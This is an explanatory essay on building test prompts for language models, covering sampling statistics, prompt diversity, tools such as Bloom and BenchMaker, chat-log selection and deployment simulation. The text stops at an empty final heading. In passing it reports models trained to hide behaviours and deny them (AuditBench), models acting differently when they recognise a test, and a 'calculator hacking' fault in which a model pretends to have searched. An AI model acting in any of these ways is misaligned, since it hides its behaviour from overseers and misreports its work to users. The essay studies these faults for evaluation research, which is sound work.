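# Generating diverse and realistic test prompts for language models, and the risks of optimised prompt generators

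## What test prompts are for and what makes a set of them good

A test prompt is text that someone sends to a language model to examine its reply. Language models are programs that learn from large bodies of text to produce more of it, and chat assistants and coding agents run on them. Nobody can tell from a model's code how it will behave, so developers, outside researchers and government institutes test it with prompts. For years people wrote most of these prompts by hand, but increasingly they use another language model, called a prompt generator, to write them.

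A test has five parts. The prompt is the input, which may be a single question, a long conversation, or a task with files and tools attached. The target model is the model under test. It produces a reply, and a judge (a person, a fixed rule or another language model) turns the reply into a score, such as right or wrong, or harmful or harmless. Testers usually publish the average score over a set of prompts.

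Chance affects this figure in two ways. Most models pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can earn different scores on different tries. The tester also uses only a few of the possible prompts, and a different selection could give a different figure. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. The average score then estimates how the model would do on that whole population, so its meaning depends heavily on what the population is.

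### Estimating a rate and finding a failure

Testers use prompts for two purposes. The first is to estimate how often a behaviour will occur once people are using the model. For this, the prompts should be a fair sample of what users send, so most of them will be dull. The second is to find failures that are rare in use but serious. For this, the prompts should be concentrated where failures are likely, and a fair sample would waste effort. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) note in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that the usual test sets serve both purposes at once.

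Finding rare failures takes many independent prompts. If a model fails on a fraction *p* of prompts, the chance that *n* independent prompts reveal no failures is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that when one prompt in 100 causes a failure, a tester needs 299 prompts to bring that chance below 5%. When one prompt in 1,000 does, the tester needs 2,995. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used adversarial set, the tester would see no failures at that second rate 59% of the time. Yet one failure in 1,000 is a very high rate for a popular product. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a model can look safe in a small trial but still give out dangerous information when it handles billions of requests. A failure that occurs once in a million requests would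 occur a thousand times in a billion.

So testers search for failures instead of waiting for them to turn up. As a result, the share of failures among the prompts they find no longer indicates how common failures are in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with a set of real user prompts that the company had selected because they made earlier models misbehave. They used scores on that set to predict whether various kinds of forbidden content would become more or less common after a new release. Where the true rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the predictions got the direction right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Predictions from an ordinary sample of conversations were right 92% of the time.

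A test with no failures has the same weakness. Kaur shows that it puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use unless something ties the test prompts to real ones, because the model might fail only on a kind of request that the test set barely contains.

Some tools report how often a model shows a behaviour, but only on prompts that the tools generate. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that takes a behaviour chosen by a researcher, generates scenarios in which it might occur, and reports how often and how severely it did. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) places Bloom among the methods that measure behaviour over a population of inputs, and separates these from automated red teaming, the search for inputs that make a model fail. That classification is fair, but Bloom's population is the set of scenarios it generates. If a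 model flattered the user in 12% of them, real users might encounter flattery far less often, or more often. The figure is still useful for comparing two models on the same scenarios.

### Diversity, realism, difficulty and validity

Several properties matter in a set of prompts. *Diversity* is how much the prompts differ from one another in wording, subject or the skill they test. *Realism* is how closely they resemble the prompts the target model receives in actual use. It matters partly because models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it. *Difficulty* is how often target models fail the prompts. If every model passes or every model fails, the set can't be used to distinguish better models from worse ones.

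*Validity* means that the prompts test what they are meant to test. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers had to design tests for things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies it to language models and breaks it into parts. One part, content validity, is whether the tasks represent all the important aspects of what is being measured. A test of honesty made up entirely of questions about book references would have poor content validity, even if each question was good.

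Raising one of these properties often lowers another. Suppose a tester wants to know whether an assistant invents references, and starts with a student's request for three papers on sleep and memory. The target model can recall real papers on this subject and passes every time. The tester makes the prompt harder by asking for three papers from Bulgarian journals of the 1970s, with page numbers. The model starts inventing references, but the prompt is less realistic, because hardly any user sends such a request. The tester then adds requests for recipes, poems and spreadsheet formulas. The subjects are more varied, but nobody expects references in a recipe, so a good part of the set doesn't test the behaviour. Going back to messages from real users restores the realism, but it also brings back the easy prompts and many near-copies of them, since a lot of students write the same essay.

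These tendencies have exceptions. A librarian's real question can be both hard and realistic, though someone has to find it. Which property a tester can give up depends on the aim. An estimate of a rate is of little use if the prompts are unrealistic. A search for failures can use less realistic prompts, but they must still be valid, because a "failure" on a broken prompt doesn't show a fault in the model.

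### Why developers generate prompts

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and released Bloom, argues for generating tests on practical grounds. Tests take a long time to develop, and then they leak into the training data of new models, or the models become so capable that the tests no longer measure anything of interest.

The coding test SWE-bench Verified went through all of this in eighteen months. Each problem gives the target model a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and asks for a fix. The judge is a set of automatic checks that came with the original human fix and are hidden from the model. The problems already existed in public project histories, so the work was in checking them. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 problems, with three developers on each, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reports that GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them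 at the launch in August 2024. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, and OpenAI stopped reporting results on the test.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is leakage. OpenAI probed three models from three companies, and each could reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of the task for at least some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given little more than a problem's identification number. The second is faulty problems. Engineers audited 138 problems that an OpenAI model had not consistently solved over 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), so at least 16% of the whole set is faulty. In one faulty problem, the hidden checks required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress,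 had put the error rate at 5–10% on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

The audit also shows that flaws in a problem can be mistaken for difficulty. More than half of the problems that a strong model kept failing were broken. As models improve, they solve more of the sound problems, so broken ones make up a growing share of those left unsolved.

A pass can also mislead. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the independent testing organisation METR had four maintainers of the original projects review solutions that the automatic checks had accepted. The maintainers would have rejected many of them. The review covered only 95 of the 500 problems, but a gap between passing the checks and doing acceptable work makes the test less valid, whatever the gap's exact size.

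OpenAI at first recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro. Scores on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of those problems were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation.

A prompt generator solves some of these problems. It can write new prompts for every test, so that no earlier model has trained on them, and it can write thousands in the time an expert needs for a few. But generating prompts doesn't by itself make them valid. Tasks written by a language model can be ambiguous or impossible just as easily as tasks taken from a project's history, and the model can produce them much faster.

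Perez, Ringer and colleagues took up that problem early, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), which most later work on generating tests builds on. They had language models write 154 test sets. For the simplest, they instructed a model to write yes/no questions about some behaviour; for more complicated ones, they used several stages in which models wrote examples and then filtered them. Crowdworkers paid to check the results rated the examples as highly relevant to the behaviour and agreed with 90–100% of the answer labels, in some cases more than they did for comparable sets written by people. This is good evidence that the individual questions were valid, but someone who rates questions one at a time can't easily notice when one rewords another.

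### What repetition costs

Repetition matters because a repeated prompt adds to the count without adding much information. Suppose a tester starts from 10 scenarios and has a generator write 5 variants of each, which makes 50 prompts. (A description or example from which a generator produces many prompts is called a seed; here each scenario is one.) If the target model fails on one variant of a scenario, it will probably fail on the other four. Let ρ be the correlation between scores within a scenario. It is 0 when the variants behave like unrelated prompts and 1 when all five always get the same score. The number of independent prompts that would carry the same information is

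n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where *n* is the number of prompts and *m* the number of variants per scenario. With ρ = 0.6 this gives 50 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 50 / 3.4, or about 15. The divisor is the "design effect", which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for household surveys in 1965. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines ρ as the share of all the variance in scores that lies between the groups.

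More variants barely help:

| Scenarios | Variants of each | Prompts | Equivalent independent prompts (ρ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 14.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 16.4 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 |

With 10 scenarios, the value in the last column can never exceed 10 / 0.6, or about 16.7, however many variants the generator writes. Adding 40 scenarios would raise that value far more than adding 450 variants.

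This loss widens the margin of error. If the target model failed on 20% of the 50 prompts, the textbook formula for independent prompts would give a margin of about 11 percentage points either way. With 15 effective prompts, the margin is about 20 points. The 20-point figure is rough. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the textbook formula for any test with fewer than a few hundred items, and Kaur calls the use of an effective sample size in such calculations a first approximation. But the direction and rough size of the loss are clear enough. Repetition also makes a model with a rare fault more likely to get a clean result, so the 299 prompts in the earlier calculation have to be independent.

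Real test sets can be worse than the example. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 question variants for each underlying rule, and the correlation within a rule averages 0.9, so its thousands of questions are only about as informative as 130 independent ones. Correcting for this widens the margin of error on a score of 75% from 1.2 points to 7.5, and the three leading models, which had seemed clearly ranked, can no longer be distinguished. Other test sets are affected much less. Miller compared margins with and without the correction on reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. The corrected margin was three times as wide on DROP but only 10% wider on RACE-H.

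A tester has to measure the correlation rather than guess it from the prompts' wording, because ρ describes the target model's scores. Five variants that share hardly a word may still all pass or all fail, and two prompts that differ by one word may get opposite results.

### Reinforcement learning

The generators described so far follow instructions. Developers can also train a generator to write prompts that score highly on some objective, usually by reinforcement learning. The model in training is called the *policy*. Given some context, it assigns a probability to every text it might write next. It writes a batch of prompts, and a program gives each one a number, the *reward*, which might be 1 if the target model fails on the prompt and 0 if it does not. The training program then adjusts the policy's internal parameters to make prompts with above-average reward more probable and the rest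 less so, and the cycle repeats, often thousands of times. Most developers add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The quantity to maximise is then the average reward minus β × KL, where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have shifted from the original ones and β sets the strength of the penalty. The starting model writes varied and readable text, and the penalty helps the policy to keep doing so. If β were zero and only failures were rewarded, a policy that had found one prompt the target model always fails on could get the maximum reward by writing that prompt every time.

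## Writing test prompts with a language model

A prompt generator can repeat itself even without reinforcement learning. Suppose a tester wants 1,000 prompts to find out whether an assistant invents references, and 1,000 times asks a language model to write a message in which a user requests academic sources. Each call is independent of the others. The model picks its words partly at random, but it favours those its training made probable. Many of the messages would probably come from students writing essays on climate change, and there might be none from a retired engineer looking for the papers behind a 1960s patent.

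Raising the *temperature* setting evens out the probabilities of the possible next words, so the model picks unlikely ones more often. This makes the prompts a little more varied, but at high temperatures the text becomes incoherent.

### Why the same prompts keep coming back

Chat models repeat themselves more than the models that developers build them from. Developers start with a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and then train it on sample replies and on people's ratings of replies. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the ratings cause much of the repetition, because people prefer familiar text. They took 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct, and used base models to compute how probable each reply was. The more probable reply tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues therefore write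 the reward as

reward = true quality + α × log(probability under the base model)

and estimate α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

This has a predictable effect on training. The policy that maximises average reward minus β × KL gives each reply a probability proportional to its base probability times exp(reward / β). Among replies of equal quality, substituting the formula for the reward leaves

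new probability ∝ (base probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α / β

Whenever α is positive, γ is above 1, and the most probable replies gain probability at the expense of the rest. For example, if the base model gives three equally good prompts probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, γ = 3 changes these to 78%, 17% and 5%. The KL penalty slows this narrowing but can't prevent it.

Zhang and colleagues' own measurements show that the ratings are only part of the cause. They had successive versions of one model, Tulu 3 70B, write poems, and scored diversity as 100% minus the average similarity between poems. The base model scored 45.4%. Training on sample replies, which involves no ratings, cut this to 20.8%, and preference training then cut it to 10.8%. So about 70% of the loss came before the ratings were used. Yun, An and colleagues, in *The Price of Format*, identify another cause in the hidden markers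 that separate the user's turn from the model's, which narrow the output even at high temperature. The problem persists in newer models. *PRISM* (2026), from October, still describes the output of chat models as concentrated on a few familiar kinds of answer.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured repetition in models' replies to requests from real chatbot users. They chose 100 requests with many possible good answers and collected 50 replies to each from every model, with 25 models in the main results. They converted each reply into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and averaged the similarity over all pairs of replies, with identical texts scoring 1. In 79% of cases, a model's replies to a request had an average similarity above 0.8, while replies to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Replies from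 different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same motto for a social media page word for word. A tester who uses several generators may therefore gain less variety than expected.

The comparison with unrelated requests exaggerates the repetition. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two replies to one request share a subject and a format. They sorted replies by idea and found that even pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues reported exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real.

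Counts of ideas are easier to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5% of them compared it to a river. The three dozen other comparisons were all far less common. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. People also compare time to a river, so nobody yet knows whether models' metaphors for it are less varied than people's. Either way, if four in five of a tester's 1,000 prompts share a scenario, most of them add very little information.

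### Making the prompts differ

The easiest way to get more varied prompts is to request many in one call. The model then generates each prompt as a continuation of the earlier ones, and it is unlikely to continue a list by repeating it. Asking for "another one" after each prompt in the same conversation works in much the same way. Zhang and colleagues also have the model state a probability beside each item, a method they call verbalized sampling. They reason that the most typical answer to a request for one joke is a stock joke, whereas the most typical answer to a request for a distribution of jokes is a varied set. On poems, stories and jokes, the method gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of asking for one item at a time.

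Much of that gain may come from asking for a list, even without probabilities. Human raters scored pairs of jokes from 1 to 4 for how different they were. Jokes requested one at a time scored 1.83, jokes from a list 2.93, and jokes from a list with probabilities 3.01. The probabilities mattered more for poems, which scored 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39 respectively. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) leaves verbalized sampling out of its main comparison because it did no better than a plain request for all the answers at once. When GPT-4o wrote up to 50 answers to simple questions, the plain request reached 89.8% coverage and verbalized sampling reached 84.3%.

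Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 competition maths questions by each method, as training data for smaller models. Before training, the small models averaged 32.8% on three maths tests. Training on questions requested one at a time lowered the average to 30.6%, while questions from lists raised it to 34.3% and verbalized sampling raised it to 36.1%. The best variant, which continued verbalized sampling over several turns of a conversation, reached 37.5%. Training on repetitive questions can thus be worse than not training at all. Zhang and colleagues did not use the questions to test models.

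Quality falls when a list gets long, so Zhang and colleagues requested only five maths questions per call, but 200 separate lists of five can still repeat one another. Showing the generator its earlier questions can make the new ones resemble them, as Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) noticed in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* when they supplied earlier questions as examples of the difficulty they wanted. To avoid this, the instruction has to present earlier prompts as ones to avoid.

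The tester can also change the instruction for every prompt. The tester lists some attributes, such as the user's occupation, the subject and the tone, with several values for each. A program then draws one value for each attribute and inserts them into the instruction. Twenty occupations, 30 subjects and five tones make 3,000 combinations, enough to give each of 1,000 prompts a different one. Another way to vary the instruction is to include a *persona*, a short description of an imaginary person.

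Attributes change the wording and subject of prompts much more than the skill they test. Yuan and colleagues added random attributes to a generator of maths questions. Word variety, measured as the entropy of word frequencies, rose from 7.09 to 8.27, and the average distance between embeddings rose from 0.618 to 0.675. Both figures were then slightly higher than those of MATH, a well-known set of questions written by people. The researchers also had a panel of models answer the questions and measured whether different models failed on different questions, as would be expected if the questions tested different skills. This measure barely changed, from 0.365 to 0.360. A question about a banker's compound interest and one about a biologist's bacteria can require the same calculation. The questions also became slightly less sound, possibly because some attributes didn't suit the task.

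Generating diverse prompts requires many personas, because a model can give the same response repeatedly when it plays the same one. For *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), researchers had a model answer 20 opinion-survey questions in the role of five different people per question, 50 times each. In 57 of the 100 combinations, it gave the same answer all 50 times. The persona changed which answer the model gave but did not make its answers more varied. Prompts can vary in many more ways than answers to a survey question with only a few options, but the result favours using 1,000 personas once each over using 20 personas 50 times each.

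Telling the generator to be original may do little to increase the number of distinct ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. An embedding-based measure of variety within each model's replies rose by 66%, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

Documents can supply subjects that neither the tester nor the generator would come up with. A program picks a different text for each call, perhaps a news article or a page from a manual, and the generator writes a prompt that a reader of that text might send. This varies the names, facts and topics but not the generator's usual phrasing, and the style of the documents also affects the prompts. When Gupta and colleagues had a generator consult the websites of the two main American parties before writing political prompts, the prompts became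 overwhelmingly neutral questions about policy. The experiment shows how a source's style can affect prompts, but it gives little evidence about the benefit of using many sources, because all the prompts drew on the same two sites.

The tester can also generate more prompts than needed and discard some. Yuan and colleagues had their generator write five candidates for every question and kept the one whose word frequencies differed most from those of the earlier questions the generator had been given as examples. Word variety, which this filter selected for, rose again, from 8.27 to 8.65, but the distance between embeddings and the measure of skills barely changed.

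A filter can't supply prompts that the generator never writes, and filtering a repetitive generator means discarding most of its drafts. If four drafts in five use the same scenario, the tester needs about 5,000 drafts to keep 1,000 that don't. Filtering can also shift the score. Gupta and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 favours itself when acting as a judge. When they dropped conversations that looked unrealistic or invalid, or in which the model seemed to recognise a test, the share of conversations showing the bias rose slightly. Testers who filter should therefore publish their filtering rule with the score.

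### Bloom

Bloom's published tests include one for delusional sycophancy, in which an assistant encourages a user's delusions. The original version, from December 2025, builds and runs a test in four stages:

1. *Understanding.* A model reads the researcher's description and any sample conversations, and writes a fuller account of how the behaviour arises and why it matters.
2. *Ideation.* A model writes scenarios. Each one specifies the situation, the user, the target model's standing instructions and a way in which the behaviour might appear.
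3. *Rollout.* A model acts out each scenario with the target model. It plays the user and makes up the output of any tools, and stops when the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
4. *Judgment.* A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and another model writes a report on the whole set.

The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues published results for four behaviours in 16 models, with three sets of 100 conversations for each pairing of behaviour and model.

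Bloom's diversity setting fixes the number of separate scenarios as a fraction of the number of tests. At 0.2 with 50 tests, the ideation model writes 10 base scenarios and 4 variations of each, so every scenario supplies five tests. The earlier worked example used the same numbers, and its 50 prompts carried only as much information as 15 independent ones. That example assumed a correlation of 0.6, but Gupta and colleagues' data also suggest that variants of a scenario tend to score alike. Variants had similar scores when the scenario's average was high or low, and differed widely only when it was near the middle of the scale.

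To check that Bloom detects real differences, Gupta and colleagues secretly instructed Claude models to behave in one of ten odd ways, such as flattering the user or growing ever more cheerful. They compared each altered model with the same model without the instructions, using 50 conversations for each. Bloom separated the two for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, where the conversations showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often. This check was fairly easy to pass, because the altered models received the same description of the behaviour that Bloom used to write the scenarios. A fault that a researcher can describe only vaguely would be harder to detect.

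To check the judge models' scores, the researchers labelled 40 conversations by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had the highest rank correlation with theirs, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.75. With so few conversations, the true correlation for Opus could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.93. The researchers had also refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which gave both an advantage over the other judges.

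Different models write quite different test prompts. Gupta and colleagues had four models write 100 prompts each for a test of political bias. Grok 4 wrote more prompts with a strong Democratic slant than the others, Kimi K2 wrote more with a strong conservative slant, and GPT-5 wrote almost only neutral ones. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly asked for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly asked about policy. A target model that shows bias only when provoked could therefore look unbiased on GPT-5's prompts and biased on Grok 4's. Giving the generator two sample prompts, one from each side of politics, made its prompts more charged in both directions. The effect of reasoning before writing is unclear. Gupta and colleagues write in their main text that it made no meaningful difference, but report in an appendix that switching it off balanced the prompts almost perfectly between left and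 right.

Results also depend on which model acts out the scenarios. With GPT-5 in this role, the altered model that grew ever more cheerful scored only about 1 point above the ordinary one, compared with about 6 points when other models ran the same scenarios. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend citing every Bloom result with its seed, which is the file that holds the description, sample conversations, choice of models and other settings.

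Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* is a newer version of Bloom built on Petri, a tool in which one model probes another in conversation. The tester now sets the number of scenarios and an optional list of named variations, instead of the diversity fraction. Five scenarios with two variations each make 15 tests, counting the originals. A "noise" variation changes a trivial detail such as the user's name, "emotional pressure" adds urgency or distress, and testers can define others, such as a user who claims to be a manager. Because each variation changes one known thing, a tester can see whether pressure makes the behaviour more common. The noise variants are still near-copies, so they should count for little when the tester calculates the margin of error.

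The new version also saves each scenario as a text file. The tester can delete an unrealistic scenario or add one by hand, then use the same files for every target model. In the original version, repeating a run could produce different scenarios. The judge now scores every conversation for realism and for signs that the target model recognised a test. An optional filter, off by default, screens the simulated user's messages for realism.

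### Generating questions that have a right answer

Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom where the judge must decide whether a proof is correct or a program works. Yuan and colleagues' generator, BenchMaker, writes multiple-choice questions with an answer key, so scoring needs no judge. Its only input is a written description of what to test. To assess it, they set out ten criteria:

| Property | Criterion | Measure |
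|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Faithfulness: clear question, correct key | Judge model's score, corrected for the length of its explanation |
| | Alignment: tests the ability requested | Same |
| Diversity | Wording | Entropy of word frequencies |
| | Meaning | Average distance between embeddings |
| | Knowledge | How far questions differ in which models they defeat |
| Difficulty | Control | Correlation between difficulty labels and models' error rates |
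| | Upper limit | Error rate on the hardest questions |
| Whole test | Effectiveness | Correlation of models' scores with their scores on a human-written test |
| | Robustness | Correlation between tests made from two wordings of one description |
| | Efficiency | Time and cost per question |

BenchMaker writes a question, a worked solution, the answer options and the answer key, checking each part before moving on. If it finds an error, it starts again. It then answers its own question several times and takes the most common answer. If that answer conflicts with the key, it compares the two lines of reasoning and decides which to keep. On maths questions, these checks raised the faithfulness score from 0.62 to 1.02, on a scale where the human-written set scores 1.

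The same checks lowered the error rate on the hardest questions from 63% to 52%. Yuan and colleagues suspect that correct answers had been marked wrong because of errors in the answer key. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also found that faulty problems had been mistaken for difficult ones.

Requesting questions of a given difficulty hardly works, so BenchMaker estimates their difficulty after writing them. On questions modelled on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the difficulty that Yuan and colleagues requested had a correlation of only 0.02 with how often models failed. The generator's own difficulty ratings of its finished questions had a correlation of 0.09, and how often its answers to them differed from the answer key had a correlation of 0.42. BenchMaker uses this last measure to pick its hardest questions, then writes harder ones with those as examples. On maths,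 this and a set of written strategies for difficult questions raised the error rate on the hardest questions to 77%.

Using attributes had not changed the measure of knowledge diversity, but it rose from 0.357 to 0.403 over these last steps. Part of this rise may come from the measure itself. If most models pass every question, the questions can't differ much in which models fail them, so harder questions score higher on this measure even when they test the same skill.

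The finished questions cost about half a cent each. Twelve models' scores on them had a correlation of 0.967 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, so the two tests put the models in nearly the same order. Yuan and colleagues checked 80 questions by hand and found six faulty (7.5%). A judge model caught only three of the six.

They argue that such faults don't change how two models rank, provided both score equally well on the faulty questions. That condition may often fail, because when the generator gets an answer wrong in the key, a model from the same family may make the same mistake and get credit for it.

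### Varied prompts in the search for hidden behaviour

The work so far measures variety in the prompts themselves. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested whether tools that supply varied prompts help to find a fault. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as an investigator, then questioned a target model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers compared 13 sets of tools, with 16 runs for each set on each target model.

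With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Three of the extra tools gave it unusual ways to prompt the target: supplying the first words of the target's reply, having the target write the user's message, or having the target continue plain text outside the chat format. These tools did not help when the investigator had to write the inputs itself, and it succeeded in 34.5% to 35.0% of runs. The researchers then added a helper model that wrote a varied batch of inputs for each technique and returned all the replies. Success rose to 51.6% for supplied first words, 53.2% for user messages and 58.0% for plain text. These were the three best results, ahead of every tool that examined the target model's internal workings.

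Variety probably explains only part of this gain. The helper also ran many inputs at once, whereas the investigator working without a helper never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

The investigator did slightly worse with prompts from a narrow range of scenarios than with no extra tool. The researchers gave it summaries of conversations that Petri had run from its standard instructions, many of which concern high-stakes sabotage, and its success rate fell to 30.9%. The investigator spent its questions following up ideas from the summaries. It found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without the summaries. The summaries did help it find a habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, which tends to emerge over several turns. It found this behaviour in 41 runs with the summaries and 17 without.

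The helper's benefit also depended on how the target model had learned its behaviour. With plain-text continuation, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. No tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points on models that had learned it from sample conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing.

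One of the 14 behaviours is inventing references when a user asks for sources on AI safety. A tester could write 1,000 requests for references, varying the user's occupation, tone and wording, and still miss this behaviour if AI safety was not on the list of subjects.

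## Taking test prompts from real conversations

Logs of real conversations with chatbots contain subjects that testers would not think to list, in users' own words. Some testers pick hard or informative prompts from these logs to find a model's weaknesses or to rank models. Others take a random sample to estimate how often failures occur in use.

Most logs are private. The best-known public collection is *WildChat*. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built it by offering free use of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to let them publish the conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they gathered about a million conversations from roughly 205,000 internet addresses.

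People who accept that bargain may not be typical users. In a sample of the English conversations, 62% opened with a request for help with writing or other creative work, and only 7% with a request about code. Automatic filters flagged more than 10% of user messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for exploring chat logs, shows a cluster of WildChat conversations in which people wanted prompts for the image generator Midjourney. A later, larger release of WildChat has huge spikes in daily traffic that don't look like conversation, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only the data from before September 2024.

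### Selecting hard prompts

In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built BenchBuilder, an early program for selecting test prompts. They started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a prompt to two models and vote for the better reply. After removing duplicates, longer conversations and non-English text, they grouped the prompts into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then scored each prompt out of seven, with one point each for specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. The program dropped prompts that scored below six and topics that averaged below five, which removed messages such as "hi". The resulting test, Arena-Hard, has 500 prompts, two from each of 250 remaining topics.

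Li and colleagues tested the effect of selection by applying the same program to WildChat and comparing 250 selected prompts with 250 random ones. The selected prompts confidently separated 86.7% of model pairs, and the random prompts 75.6%. The selected prompts also agreed much more closely with the ranking from human votes, scoring 88.6% against 36.4%. This score adds one point for each pair of models that both rankings confidently put in the same order, subtracts one for each pair in opposite orders, and averages over all pairs. Testers who want to rank models cheaply therefore have good reason to select prompts.

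Selection also changes the subjects of the prompts. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *WildBench*, note that more than 57% of Arena-Hard is coding and debugging, which isn't surprising because several of BenchBuilder's seven qualities favour technical questions. They tried to avoid this problem in their own test of 1,024 WildChat tasks. They kept only the last conversation from each device and discarded near-copies. They then had three models rate the difficulty of each task, and dropped those that all three rated easy. From the rest they drew a sample with roughly the same mix of task types as WildChat, and human reviewers removed nonsensical tasks. The resulting test has a realistic mix of tasks, but it is still harder than ordinary use.

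Developers still select prompts. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple statistical classifiers with reasoning models to find the most valuable data for safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models, gives results on prompts that the company selected because earlier models had handled them badly. The main model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave forbidden sexual content in 5.2% of the conversations selected for that category. From an ordinary sample of conversations, OpenAI forecast a rate of 0.07%, about 70 times lower. Compared with the previous model, GPT-5.5, the rate hardly changed on the selected prompts, but the forecast from the ordinary sample was 40% higher.

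### Deployment simulation

The ordinary sample comes from a method that OpenAI calls deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues' paper on it, which supplied the earlier comparison between selected and ordinary prompts, sets out five steps:

1. *Sampling.* A program picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the previous model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and deletes the rest. The part it keeps is called the prefix.
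2. *Replying.* The new model writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. *Auditing.* An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. *Estimating.* The developer fixes the instructions for a judge model, which labels every reply for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
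5. *Checking.* After release, the same judge labels real conversations with the new model, and the developer compares the two rates.

The earlier replies in each conversation come from the previous model, but the new model writes the reply being tested. A test can therefore reveal a fault that the previous model never had. One such fault is "calculator hacking", which first appeared in GPT-5.1. A model with this fault uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues ran their audit on a simulation of the GPT-5.1 release and concluded that it would have exposed the fault beforehand. They knew of no other new kind of misbehaviour in that period, so the only evidence of how well the audit works is one success, found in hindsight.

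The accuracy of a forecast is limited by the accuracy of the judge. Step 5 compares what the judge flags in the simulation with what it flags in real use, so if the judge missed a kind of lie in both, the forecast would still look accurate.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. They made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts in March 2026, before its release, and replaced them in April after improving the simulation. By then the model was in use, but nobody on the team had looked at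 the results.

### How good the forecasts were

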